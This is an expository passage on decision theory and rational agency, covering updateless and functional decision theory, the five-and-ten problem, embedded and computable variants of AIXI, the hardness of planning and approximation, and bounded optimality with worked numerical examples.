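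The two are equal, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) treats this as the causal reading, since deviating at one exit doesn't cause the driver to deviate at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein had already considered this solution. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a reply to their critics, they accept it as one reasonable reading but see no reason to treat it as the only one. They question why a driver who changes course at one exit should expect to behave differently at another that looks exactly the same.

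The repair removes the conflict, but looking for the best action still doesn't determine what to do. At the exit, turning off, driving on and any mixture of the two are equally good. Only the calculation over policies picks out 2/3.

Judging one action at a time can also make a bad policy look optimal. Suppose a forgetful agent has to press a red or green button in each of two identical rooms. Its reward is 1 for two reds, 2 for two greens, and 0 for one of each. If the agent habitually presses red, pressing green in this room would reduce its reward from 1 to 0, so red is the best action on every occasion, even though the best policy is to press green in both rooms.

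(The driver is also an exception to the earlier argument that a policy using chance can never be the only best one. That argument compared random policies with all the deterministic ones. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) uses a version of this example to show that chance can be strictly better when the agent can't use some of them. Here, forgetting rules out "continue, then exit".)

### Evaluating policies instead of actions

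*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, evaluates only policies. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior and follows it, without comparing policies again after each observation. It continues with probability 2/3 on the highway and one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The difference is sharpest in another of Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail cases. A researcher has a computer virus that will cost the trading AI at least \$150 million unless it pays \$100 million within a day. The virus would hurt the researcher too, so the researcher deploys it only when sure that the AI will pay. Once the virus is deployed, paying is the best action, and causal decision theory recommends it, but the best policy is to refuse, because an AI known to refuse never faces the virus.

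Choosing actions only by the evidence they provide doesn't lead to the best policy either. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* mentions a variant in which both boxes are transparent. Once an evidential agent sees the million, leaving the \$1,000 behind gives it no further evidence that the million is there, so it takes both boxes. A predictor who foresees this leaves the million-dollar box empty.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed *functional decision theory*, in which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, wherever that procedure, a copy of it or a prediction of it occurs. Cooper and colleagues explain the general idea as choosing a logical fact that determines both what the agent does and what the predictor put in the box. Changing the output would not change a medical condition that merely accompanies the behaviour, so the theory is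 meant to recommend one-boxing without recommending actions just because they would be good news.

The main criticism is that nobody has defined this precisely. A program's output is a mathematical fact, and the theory needs a rule for what would be true if that output were different. No such rule settles whether a predictor with different code and 75% accuracy counts as running the same procedure, or whether changing the output would change other mathematical facts as well. Without one, the theory gives clear answers mainly where we already know which answer we want. Causal theorists also object that the best policy can require an act the agent knows to be worse. If the researcher misjudges the AI and deploys the virus anyway, refusing costs the AI at least an extra \$50 million. A defender has to reply that this loss is worth accepting because the policy usually prevents the threat, which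 seems right when we are designing the agent but is harder to accept when we are the agent.

There may be a more conservative way to the same policies. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. Suppose it thinks the chances are equal. In the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put in the million, and in reality it forgoes \$1,000, so one-boxing is better by

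$$0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = 499{,}500$$

dollars on purely causal grounds. Cooper and colleagues generalise this to predictors that don't literally simulate anyone. They prove that with suitable beliefs about which copy or prediction it might be, a causal agent can accept every policy that is best in advance, provided that the parts of the world that depend on its policy do so smoothly. If a small change in the agent's probabilities can make them jump, there are cases where no reasonable beliefs of this kind work. The approach leaves causal decision theory alone and changes what the agent believes about its own location, which a causal theorist may or may not find easier to swallow.

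### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that knows its own source code can choose badly even when nobody is predicting it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take either a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the code of its universe, which pays whatever the agent takes. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the \$5 I get $x$, and if I take the \$10 I get $y$". If it proves one in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the \$5. Otherwise it takes the \$10.

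This looks foolproof. But let $P$ be the statement "if I take the \$5 I get \$5, and if I take the \$10 I get \$0". In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. The argument then goes as follows:

- If there is a proof of $P$, an agent with enough time finds it and takes the \$5.
- $P$ is then true. The first half holds because the \$5 does pay \$5, and the second holds because the agent doesn't take the \$10.
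- So if $P$ is provable, it is true, and the agent can prove this much from the code.
- *Löb's theorem* states that a system that can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" can also prove $P$.

The agent therefore proves $P$ and takes the \$5. It makes no logical error, and thinking for longer doesn't help, because its choice makes the statement true.

Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. If the agent is certain to take the \$5, the probability of any result given that it takes the \$10 is 0/0. We could leave the agent slightly unsure of its choice, but then what it expects from taking the \$10 depends on why it might do so. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that would choose the better action only if cosmic rays had disturbed its circuits. That agent would treat taking the \$10 as evidence that it is damaged, and may therefore expect a worse result than from taking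 the \$5.

In an online discussion of the problem, Demski points out that people can hold equally absurd beliefs without coming to harm. For example, someone who always takes the \$10 might think they would have to be blind to take the \$5. The danger is in having such a belief about the better option.

One repair is to make the agent try each action occasionally. This gives it real evidence, but as with the exploring agents of the last section, some experiments are irreversible, such as switching itself off. Another is the "chicken rule", which makes the agent take a different action if it proves that it will take a particular one. A sound agent can then never prove what it will do, and with enough time it proves that taking the \$5 yields \$5 and taking the \$10 yields \$10. Garrabrant warns that the rule is fragile, because an agent with a less orderly method of proof might fail to prove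 "I take the \$5" but prove "I take the \$5 and 1 + 1 = 2", and complete the same loop.

A commenter suggested that the agent keep an infinitesimal doubt about its own action. Garrabrant replied with a case in which a twin runs the same code, and both get nothing if they choose differently. An agent that doubts only its own action can still prove that the twin takes the \$5, which makes the \$10 look worthless again. The commenter thought the doubt should cover the twin as well. That may work here, but somebody has to decide which parts of the world the doubt should cover, and this is close to the question that functional decision theory leaves open.

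### Putting AIXI inside the world

AIXI avoids the five-and-ten problem because its actions come from outside the environments it models. Every program in its prior takes an action as input and returns an observation and a reward, so each program specifies what happens if AIXI takes either bill. AIXI never has to calculate how likely it is to take one of them. Demski and Garrabrant compare such an agent to someone playing a video game, who can hold the whole game in mind and doesn't appear in it. AIXI is uncomputable and every environment in its prior is computable, so no program in the prior describes a world that contains AIXI.

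The obvious way to make AIXI part of its world is to let one program generate everything, including AIXI's actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls the resulting agent "joint AIXI". It puts a simplicity prior on the whole history, so it treats an action it considers as evidence about which program generates its world. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem, one program has the agent one-box nine times in ten and fills the opaque box, while another has it two-box nine times in ten and leaves the box empty. If the programs start with equal weight, considering one-boxing raises the first program's weight to 90%, whereas ordinary AIXI would leave it at 50%. Joint AIXI therefore reasons evidentially, while ordinary AIXI reasons causally.

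People had long assumed that joint AIXI would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter tried to prove it. They let an adversary choose the actions, since AIXI's actions don't come from any program in the prior. They used a simple environment in which each action is 0 or 1 and the reward is a copy of the action. But for some uncomputable sequence of actions, joint AIXI never reliably assigns high probability to the next reward matching the action. The probability it gives to the whole correct sequence of rewards tends to 0. Under ordinary AIXI's prior, this probability stays above a fixed positive number, because the copying environment has a fixed weight and assigns probability 1 to every correct reward.

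However, the predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever the adversary does, if we scale up the joint prior's probabilities to make up for programs that stop making predictions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance. They also don't know whether joint AIXI, choosing its own actions, would ever produce a sequence that makes its predictions fail. They have proved that its predictions can fail against an adversary, but not that it acts badly.

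They are more hopeful about "reflective" AIXI, which has access to an oracle that can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle, so its environments can contain agents like itself. This version still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear what the agent would do if it could improve its own program.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, builds a more positive theory from the same starting point. Its agents have beliefs about *universes*, each of which describes an environment together with the agent's own behaviour, so they predict their own actions as well as their environment. The main assumption, called a "grain of truth", is that the agent gives the real universe a positive probability.

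When agents learn about each other, it is hard to ensure that each considers the other's actual policy possible. If we add one agent's policy to those the other considers possible, the other's best policy may change, and the new policy may be missing from the first agent's list. Adding it changes the first agent's policy, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues prove the existence of a predictor, the *Reflective Universal Inductor*, that avoids this regress. It covers all computable universes and can also predict universes whose inhabitants use it.

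Given a grain of truth, they prove that each agent's predictions converge to the truth and that the agents come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of other agents. Such agents can cooperate where causal reasoning would lead them to defect. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma in which both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. If the other copy cooperates with a fixed probability $p$, cooperating is worth $2p$ and defecting $2p + 1$, so causal agents defect and get 1 each. An agent that expects its copy to match its action compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. It also cooperates if it expects a match with 90% probability, because cooperating is then worth 1.8 and defecting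 1.2.

The simplicity prior favors this reasoning, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues regard this kind of evidential reasoning as rational for an embedded agent. Their view will not persuade a two-boxer, and a theory that treats actions as evidence presumably must also address the problem of evidential blackmail.

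The convergence theorem also does not solve the problem of the dogmatic prior, because it covers only the history that actually occurs. An agent that expects nothing from the \$10 bill, always takes the \$5, and correctly predicts that it will is making a best response to its beliefs.

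## Can the best action be computed?

If the judges agree on a prior, a utility function and a rule for comparing actions, the best action is well defined, but the agent still has to find it. There may be no program that computes the best action, or computing it may take longer than the agent has. It may even be that no fast program can guarantee to come close. No program can compute AIXI's actions, because of its prior. Even an agent that knows its environment perfectly can run out of time to find the best action.

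### Why no program computes AIXI

The simplicity prior weights environments by description length, and no program can calculate description lengths. Suppose one could, and that it was 50,000 bits long. We could then write a second program that goes through all strings in order, uses the first program to measure each one, and prints the first string whose description length exceeds a million bits. The second program consists of the first one, a short loop and the number 1,000,000, so it might be 51,000 bits long. Yet it prints a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. The measuring program therefore can't exist. (Making it longer doesn't help, because we can raise the million to a far larger number at the cost of a few bits.)

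We can still approach the right answer by running all programs side by side and keeping track of the shortest one that has printed a given string so far. Its length is our estimate of the string's description length. The estimate falls whenever a shorter program prints the string, and it eventually reaches the true value. But we never learn that it has, because a shorter program that is still running might print the string later.

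Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, call a quantity *limit computable* if it has an *anytime algorithm*. Such an algorithm gives an answer whenever we interrupt it, and its answers converge to the correct one if we leave it running. For example, an anytime algorithm for deciding whether a program halts can run the program, answer "no" while it runs, and switch to "yes" if it stops. We can't generally tell whether a "no" will later change. Leike and Hutter consider limit computability the minimum requirement for any ideal of a perfect agent.

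The simplicity prior is limit computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) shows that it remains so when its probabilities are scaled up to make up for programs that stop making predictions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that a third version, which counts only the programs that go on predicting forever, is not limit computable. An algorithm that tries to identify those programs can keep revising its answer forever, because a program that has printed nothing for a year may print again, and one that has just printed a bit may never print another.

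AIXI itself is not limit computable either, partly because it has to pick the better of two actions even when they are almost equally good. Suppose the estimated values of going left and right are 0.501 and 0.500, then 0.5000 and 0.5001, and so on, repeatedly switching order as both approach 0.5. An algorithm that always picks the action with the higher current estimate will never settle on one.

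Leike and Hutter's main result is that we can avoid this by accepting an action whose value is within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best. The algorithm can then keep its current choice until another action's estimated value is higher by more than $\varepsilon/2$. Once the estimates are accurate enough, it will switch at most once more. A variant of BayesExp, the agent that explores in bursts, is also limit computable.

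This is less useful than it sounds, because we can't compute in advance how long an anytime algorithm must run before its estimates settle. The longest running time among $n$-bit programs that eventually halt grows faster than any computable function of $n$. An agent with a deadline therefore gets an answer in time, but no assurance about its quality.

### A near-optimal table that nobody can find

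A result from Leike and Hutter's work on bad priors seems to contradict all this. They proved that no computable policy reaches the highest possible universal intelligence, but that computable policies can come as close to it as we like.

The proof uses discounting. If two policies act identically for the first $k$ steps, their values can differ by at most the share of the total weight that belongs to later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, this share is $0.9^k$, which falls below 0.01 at $k = 44$. So a policy that does whatever AIXI would do for 44 steps and always goes left after that scores within 0.01 of AIXI. This policy is computable because a program can store its first 44 steps in a finite lookup table.

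With two possible actions and two possible observations per step, the table needs one bit for each of $2^{44} - 1$ histories, or about 2.2 terabytes. With the right table on an ordinary hard disk, a simple machine would therefore be almost as intelligent as AIXI by this measure. A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, needs a table that covers 459 steps and has about $10^{138}$ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

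The proof defines the disk's entries as AIXI's actions, which no program computes, so it gives no method for filling the disk. A finite table is "computable" only in the sense that some program prints it, which is also true of a table recording which of the first million programs halt.

We can't find the right table by trial and error either. For any given table, a program can produce an estimate of its score that rises towards the true value, but we don't know when to stop, since a mediocre estimate may still be rising. If we knew the highest possible score to three decimal places, we could run the estimates for all tables in parallel and take the first one to get within 0.005 of it, which would give us a nearly optimal agent. But calculating those three digits is as hard as the original problem.

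### A known environment with too many states

Much of AIXI's difficulty comes from having to consider every computable environment. Suppose instead that the agent knows its environment exactly, and that the environment is a Markov decision process, so the past matters only through the current state. If the agent can also see the state, it can find the best policy by *linear programming*, which means minimising or maximising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities.

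Here is a robot with two states. When its battery is charged, it can work, which earns 1 and leaves the battery flat, or rest, which earns nothing and keeps the charge. When the battery is flat, it can recharge, which earns nothing, or twitch, which earns 0.3 and leaves the battery flat. With a discount factor of 0.9, write $V_C$ and $V_F$ for the values of being charged and flat. Each state has to be worth at least as much as any action available in it, so we look for the smallest values that satisfy

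$$V_C \ge 1 + 0.9V_F,\qquad V_C \ge 0.9V_C,\qquad V_F \ge 0.9V_C,\qquad V_F \ge 0.3 + 0.9V_F.$$

The solution is $V_C \approx 5.26$ and $V_F \approx 4.74$. The two sides of the inequalities are equal for working when charged and for recharging when flat, so these are the best actions. In general, there is one unknown for each state and one inequality for each state-action pair.

Computer scientists call a program fast, or *polynomial-time*, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Linear programming has had such algorithms since Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method, but Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of arithmetic operations they need can grow with the number of digits in the data. Writing a probability as 0.5000001 instead of 0.5 could therefore require more operations, as well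 as making each one slower. In November 2026, OpenAI showed that this is avoidable by giving a *strongly polynomial* algorithm, whose number of operations depends only on the number of unknowns and inequalities. Yinyu Ye had already proved a guarantee of this kind in 2011 for decision processes with a fixed discount factor, but it weakened as the discount factor approached 1. Kalai (2026) lists a related result in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best strategy in a game of chance between two opponents who both see everything.

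So planning in a fully visible world is easy relative to the number of states, but that number can be enormous. Suppose the robot lives on a grid of 100 squares, has 10 battery levels and must track 20 doors that may be open or closed. This gives $100 \times 10 \times 2^{20}$ states, or about a billion. Another 20 doors raise this to about $10^{15}$, although the description of the house is hardly longer. Chess has short rules but more than $10^{40}$ positions. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that no polynomial-time program can determine the winner from every position in a version of chess played on boards of any size.

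### When the agent can't see the state

Agents rarely see the whole state of the world. In a *partially observed* Markov decision process, the agent gets only an observation that depends on the state, like the driver who hears a radio bulletin about a bridge. The best action after an observation may depend on what came before it, so a policy has to choose actions based on histories instead of states.

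With two actions and two possible observations, the number of policies explodes.

| Number of decisions | Histories to cover | Deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | about $10^{308}$ |

There are cleverer methods than checking each policy, but Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the problem itself is hard. They considered processes that last no more steps than there are states, and showed that deciding whether any policy reaches a given expected reward is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and "complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and is as hard as any other in it. In outline, their proof has the environment pick one condition from a long list at the start. The agent can't see which one, so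 to be sure of success, its actions have to satisfy every condition, while chance settles some of the details along the way.

If the process can go on forever, no program can solve the problem. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that it is undecidable whether some policy exceeds a given chance of success. This is true even if there are only finitely many states and the agent knows its environment perfectly, observes nothing and only chooses a sequence of actions. One can build an environment in which the successful sequences encode the steps of a computer, so deciding whether such a sequence exists would solve the halting problem.

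Discounting later rewards weakens this result, because a program can then look far enough ahead to get within any fixed distance of the optimum, just as a table of 44 steps could come within 0.01 of AIXI. Here the environment is known, so the program can actually fill in the table, given enough time. But it can't always determine whether the optimum is exactly at a threshold or just above it.

### When coming close is also hard

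An agent that lacks the time to find the best action can sometimes find one that is nearly as good. For example, when packing a suitcase with a weight limit, fast programs can guarantee a selection worth at least 99% of the most valuable one possible, or 99.9% with more time. For other problems, including some with no uncertainty and only one decision to make, even a nearly optimal action is hard to find.

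Suppose a hotel manager has to divide the guests between two wings, and some pairs of guests are feuding. Utility is the number of feuding pairs that end up in different wings. Computer scientists call this problem Max Cut. Tossing a coin for each guest separates half the feuding pairs on average. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method, based on a technique called semidefinite programming. It gives each guest an arrow of length 1 that may point in any direction in a space of many dimensions, instead of a choice between two wings. A pair whose arrows are at an angle $\theta$ contributes

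$$\frac{1 - \cos\theta}{2},$$

which is 1 if they point in opposite directions and 0 if they coincide. A fast program can choose the arrows to make the total as large as possible (to any desired accuracy). The total is at least as high as the best real division can achieve, since any real division is an arrangement of arrows in just two opposite directions. A random cut through the origin then splits the arrows between the two wings, and it separates a pair with probability $\theta/180°$.

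If three guests are all feuding with each other, the best arrows are 120° apart. Each pair contributes 0.75, for a total of 2.25. The random cut separates each pair with probability 2/3, so it separates 2 pairs on average, which is the most any division can separate. The ratio of the separation probability to the contribution is lowest at about 134°, at 0.878. The method therefore guarantees an average of at least 87.8% of the optimum for any list of feuds.

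For decades nobody knew whether a fast program could guarantee, say, 90%. The answer depended on the *Unique Games Conjecture*, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, we assign each guest to one of several floors and try to satisfy a list of requests such as "B must be exactly one floor above A". In each request, one guest's floor determines the other's. If some assignment satisfies every request, we can find it quickly by trying each floor for one guest and working out where everyone else has to go. Khot conjectured that the problem is much harder when a few requests have to fail. According to the conjecture, with enough floors, it is *NP-hard* even to distinguish lists where we can satisfy 99% of the requests from lists where we can satisfy at most 1%. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a fast program can check a proposed solution, and an NP-hard problem is at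 least as hard as all of them.

OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) explains that the conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming. For the hotel manager, the limit is about 87.86%. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, noted that OpenAI's paper also proves the main consequences without relying on the conjecture. These cover Max Cut and all constraint satisfaction problems, in which the aim is to satisfy as many constraints of given kinds as possible. *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, adds that the proof of the conjecture has a formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

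An agent that always takes a nearly best action would have to solve problems that computer scientists believe no fast program can solve. Choosing well is even harder when the agent can observe only part of the state of its environment. Christopher Lusena, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk showed in 2001 that, for several kinds of partially observed process, fast programs are unlikely to guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimal reward.

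### What the hardness results assume

All these results concern the worst case. No fast program does well on every list of feuds, but one family of hard lists is enough to make that true. If the feuds can be drawn on paper as lines between guests without any lines crossing, a fast program can find the best division. A real hotel may well get close to the optimum every night. Whether hardness matters for a given agent depends on which problems its environment produces, and a proof of NP-hardness doesn't show which problems those are.

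The results also assume that P, the class of yes-or-no problems that fast programs can solve, differs from NP. If they were equal, a fast program could find the best division of any hotel. Almost everyone in the field expects them to differ, but nobody has proved it. In a post from 24 November 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson put his confidence that they differ at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after a surprise in October, then raised it a little when Anthropic and OpenAI proved that an algebraic counterpart of P differs from the counterpart of NP.

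The surprise was the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis. This hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables makes a formula of a certain simple form true. It held that any program needs time that grows exponentially, like $2^{cn}$ for some fixed positive $c$. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports, OpenAI found an algorithm whose running time is, apart from a polynomial factor,

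$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, which refutes the hypothesis but leaves the running time far above any polynomial. The improvement also grows slowly with $n$. With a million variables and logarithms to base 2, $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ is still about 0.97. The algorithm doesn't speed up every problem in NP. The best method for the travelling salesman problem still takes time of about $2^n$, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

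The refutation is a reason to be cautious about claims that a best action is infeasible to compute. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems need nearly exponential time. Those arguments no longer support their conclusions, though the conclusions may still be true.

### AIXItl

Hutter tried to make AIXI computable with an agent called AIXItl. It considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ units of time per step. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward from following that program. At each step, AIXItl runs all the programs and takes the action from the one with the highest estimate.

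A program that greatly overestimated its expected reward would win this contest every time, so Hutter admits a program only if there is a proof that it never overestimates its expected reward under AIXI's prior. Before its first action, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a chosen length and discards every program without such a proof. If three admitted programs estimate their expected rewards at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.45, AIXItl can safely follow the second, which will earn at least 0.5 on average if AIXI's prior is right.

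AIXItl is optimal in the sense that no program within the limits on length, time and proof has a higher justified rating after any history. This comparison leaves out many good programs, because a program might perform superbly even if nobody can prove anything useful about how well it will do. Such proofs are normally unavailable for large neural networks.

The running time per step is proportional to $t \cdot 2^l$. If $l$ is 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word in a text file, and $t$ is one second per program, choosing a single action takes about $4 \times 10^{22}$ years, or roughly three trillion times the age of the universe. Few interesting programs are that short.

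AIXItl is therefore computable but just as useless in practice. It also falls outside the class of programs it is compared with, because it takes about $2^l$ times as long as they do. An agent with only one second per step can't run it. Bounded optimality avoids this mismatch by defining the optimum as the best program that the agent's own machine can run.

### Approximation undermines convergence

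A more modest plan is to keep the simplicity prior as an ideal and use a computable approximation to it, for example by ignoring programs that take too long to produce each bit. The philosopher Sven Neth argues that this plan conflicts with the usual defence of the prior.

Two familiar objections to the prior are that it depends on an arbitrary reference machine and that no program can compute it. Its defenders reply to the first that predictors with different machines almost surely come to agree as they see more data, and to the second that computable approximations exist. Neth objects that they can't give both answers at once, because the approximations need not come to agree.

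His argument relies on a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable predictor that assigns a probability to each next bit, we can build a sequence that defeats it by computing its most probable next bit at each step and writing down the opposite. The predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so the probability it assigns to the first $n$ bits shrinks towards zero. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. Every such predictor therefore fails to predict some computable sequence, whereas the simplicity prior gives every computable sequence some weight.

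A very simple predictor shows how this works. Laplace's rule gives a 0 the probability

$$\frac{\text{number of 0s so far} + 1}{\text{number of bits so far} + 2}.$$

We start with a 0. Laplace's rule then gives another 0 a probability of 2/3, so we write a 1, the less likely bit. The two bits are now equally likely, and we break ties with a 0. Continuing this way produces the obvious pattern 010101…, but Laplace's rule never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2.

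Suppose a second predictor starts by giving half its weight to this alternating sequence and half to Laplace's rule. After ten bits, it gives the pattern a probability of more than 99.9% of continuing. Laplace's rule still gives the next bit a probability of 1/2, and the two predictions will never converge, however long the sequence continues. The second predictor also fails to learn some patterns, but a different set of them.

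Putnam's construction applies to sophisticated approximations to the simplicity prior as well as to Laplace's rule, which is a crude stand-in for one. Two approximations may differ because they use different reference machines, or the same machine with different time limits. If each misses a pattern that the other can detect, more data is not guaranteed to bring their predictions together. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, according to which a predictor in this position must even assign some probability to *polarisation*, in which shared evidence drives two predictors towards the greatest possible disagreement.

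We could require all acceptable approximations to miss the same computable patterns. They would then converge, but we would have ruled out those patterns before seeing any data, and the simplicity prior was appealing because it rules out no computable pattern.

A defender might reply that the approximation is only a calculating tool and that the agent's real beliefs are given by the uncomputable prior, just as an engineer can use 3.14 without believing that π ends there. Neth doubts that this reply works, because everything a physical agent represents and does fits a computable prior, and it is unclear what would make it true that the agent has an uncomputable one instead.

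This seems right, although the problem probably does little harm to prediction in practice. Each sequence in Putnam's construction is built to defeat one particular predictor, and two approximations with similar programming languages and generous time limits will both learn most of the patterns that people care about. But they will agree partly because their designers made similar choices. Someone who chose a strange language or a short time limit could disagree with them forever, and more data might not settle who was right.

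## What is best for an agent with limited computation?

If an agent can't compute the best action in the time it has, we need another way to judge how well it is doing. A chess player with two minutes left will find the best move only by luck, but some ways of using those two minutes are better than others. Russell and Subramanian proposed bounded optimality, which applies the word "best" to the agent's program instead of its actions.

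### Four standards

Russell and Subramanian compare four standards. The classical one, *perfect rationality*, requires the agent to always take the action with the highest expected utility. Choosing takes time, so no agent meets this standard outside trivial environments.

*Calculative rationality* requires only that the agent eventually return the action that was best when it started thinking. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game meets this standard, even though it may take $10^{50}$ times too long and lose on time before it moves.

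An agent with *metalevel rationality* chooses the best combination of a computation and the resulting action for each decision, accounting for the time the computation takes.

*Bounded optimality* requires only that an agent run the best program its machine can run. Any particular action or computation doesn't have to be the best.

### Deciding how long to decide

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good defined metalevel rationality, which he called "type II" rationality, as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Type I rationality ignores those costs. A driver who spends ten minutes working out that taking the bridge will save seven minutes is irrational in the type II sense, even if the calculation is correct.

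Working out how long to deliberate is also deliberation, which leads to a regress. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, illustrates this with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. At the lowest level, the options are amounts of money. But the saver could first choose a method for deciding, so the options also include methods. Choosing a method well takes some thought too, so the options also include ways of choosing a method, and so on. Each new level improves on the last for the same reason, so there is no obvious place to stop, and the problem gets harder every time.

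Some theorists follow the levels to an infinite limit and look for an option that is best there. Thorstad objects that this has little to do with the problems that people with limited minds face. The philosopher Jon Elster proposes stopping at some level and simply acting. Everyone does this in practice, but the proposal gives no rule for where to stop, and an agent that stops early has no guarantee of doing even reasonably well.

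Good applied his idea to chess, suggesting a fairly simple procedure for choosing which lines of play to examine. Russell and Subramanian point out that this procedure is far from optimal, and that an agent trying to optimize a single decision can't justify using it. Such an agent ought to look for the best lines to examine, which may be harder than choosing a move.

Choosing between programs stops the regress, because a program already specifies all the thinking that the agent will do, including any thinking about how long to think. The rest of the world keeps changing while a machine runs the program, and the outcome is a history with some utility. If the program takes 30 seconds to choose a method and 10 seconds to use it, the history includes a delay of 40 seconds, and the history's utility already accounts for any effect of that delay. The agent doesn't have to choose its own program,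 because the designer has done so.

Thorstad instead proposes judging each level separately. How to act, how to decide, and how to choose a way of deciding are three problems, each with its own best answer, and nobody has to solve them all at once. People probably face only the lowest few levels, because they can't control anything higher.

On this view, a good way of thinking can produce a bad action. Suppose a bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together and the bat costs \$1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so it may be rational to accept most of them unchecked. But someone who bets on 10 cents has made a bad bet. Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of bounded rationality, called behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad thinks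 judging actions only by the deliberation behind them hides the mistake.

I would not expect a bounded-optimal agent to be free of such mistakes either, and the definition allows them.

An agent with limited computation may run the best program available for its machine and still sometimes choose an action that is plainly worse than another.

### The best program for a machine

Let $M$ be a machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs it can run, and $V_\mu(l, M)$ the expected utility of the history that results when $M$ runs program $l$ in environment $\mu$. A bounded-optimal program is

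$$l_{\text{opt}} \in \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} \sum_\mu w(\mu)\, V_\mu(l, M).$$

This is the formula for an optimal policy, with programs in place of policies. A program running on a machine produces a policy, which depends partly on how long the program takes. The agent does nothing while the program is computing, so a program that finds the right move too late in effect has a policy of doing nothing. Many policies that a program could compute with enough time are therefore unavailable to the agent.

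A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has $2^{2^{26}}$ possible programs. At least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess, so the computer can meet the standard. Russell and Subramanian could not say which one, and turned to a smaller problem.

An agent has to act by a deadline, and a signal marks the deadline. It has three rules for choosing an action. The quick rule takes 2 seconds and recommends an action with an expected utility of 0.2. The medium rule takes 5 seconds and yields 0.5, and the slow rule takes 7 seconds and yields 0.7. A program is a list of rules to run in order. At the signal, or when it finishes the list, the agent follows the best rule it has completed. If it has completed none, its utility is 0.

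Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time from 0 to 10 seconds, and the agent runs the quick rule and then the medium one. The quick rule finishes after 2 seconds and the medium one after 7. The deadline falls between these times with probability 0.5 and later with probability 0.3, so the program is worth

$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25.$$

The table compares this case with one where the deadline is known to be at 8 seconds, and one where there is no deadline but each second of thinking carries a penalty of 0.05.

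| Program | Deadline between 0 and 10 s | Deadline at 8 s | Each second costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Medium, then slow | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| All three in order | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Calculative rationality would favour the slow rule in every case, because that rule ends with the best action. But when the deadline is uncertain, the slow rule is worth less than the medium one because it often doesn't finish. Russell and Subramanian prove that when the deadline is known, the best program is the single best rule that finishes in time. When time has a fixed cost, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality after subtracting that cost.

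Running several rules can help only when the deadline is uncertain. It doesn't help with these numbers. But if the quick rule's quality were 0.4, running it before the medium rule would be worth 0.35, and no single rule would be worth more than 0.32.

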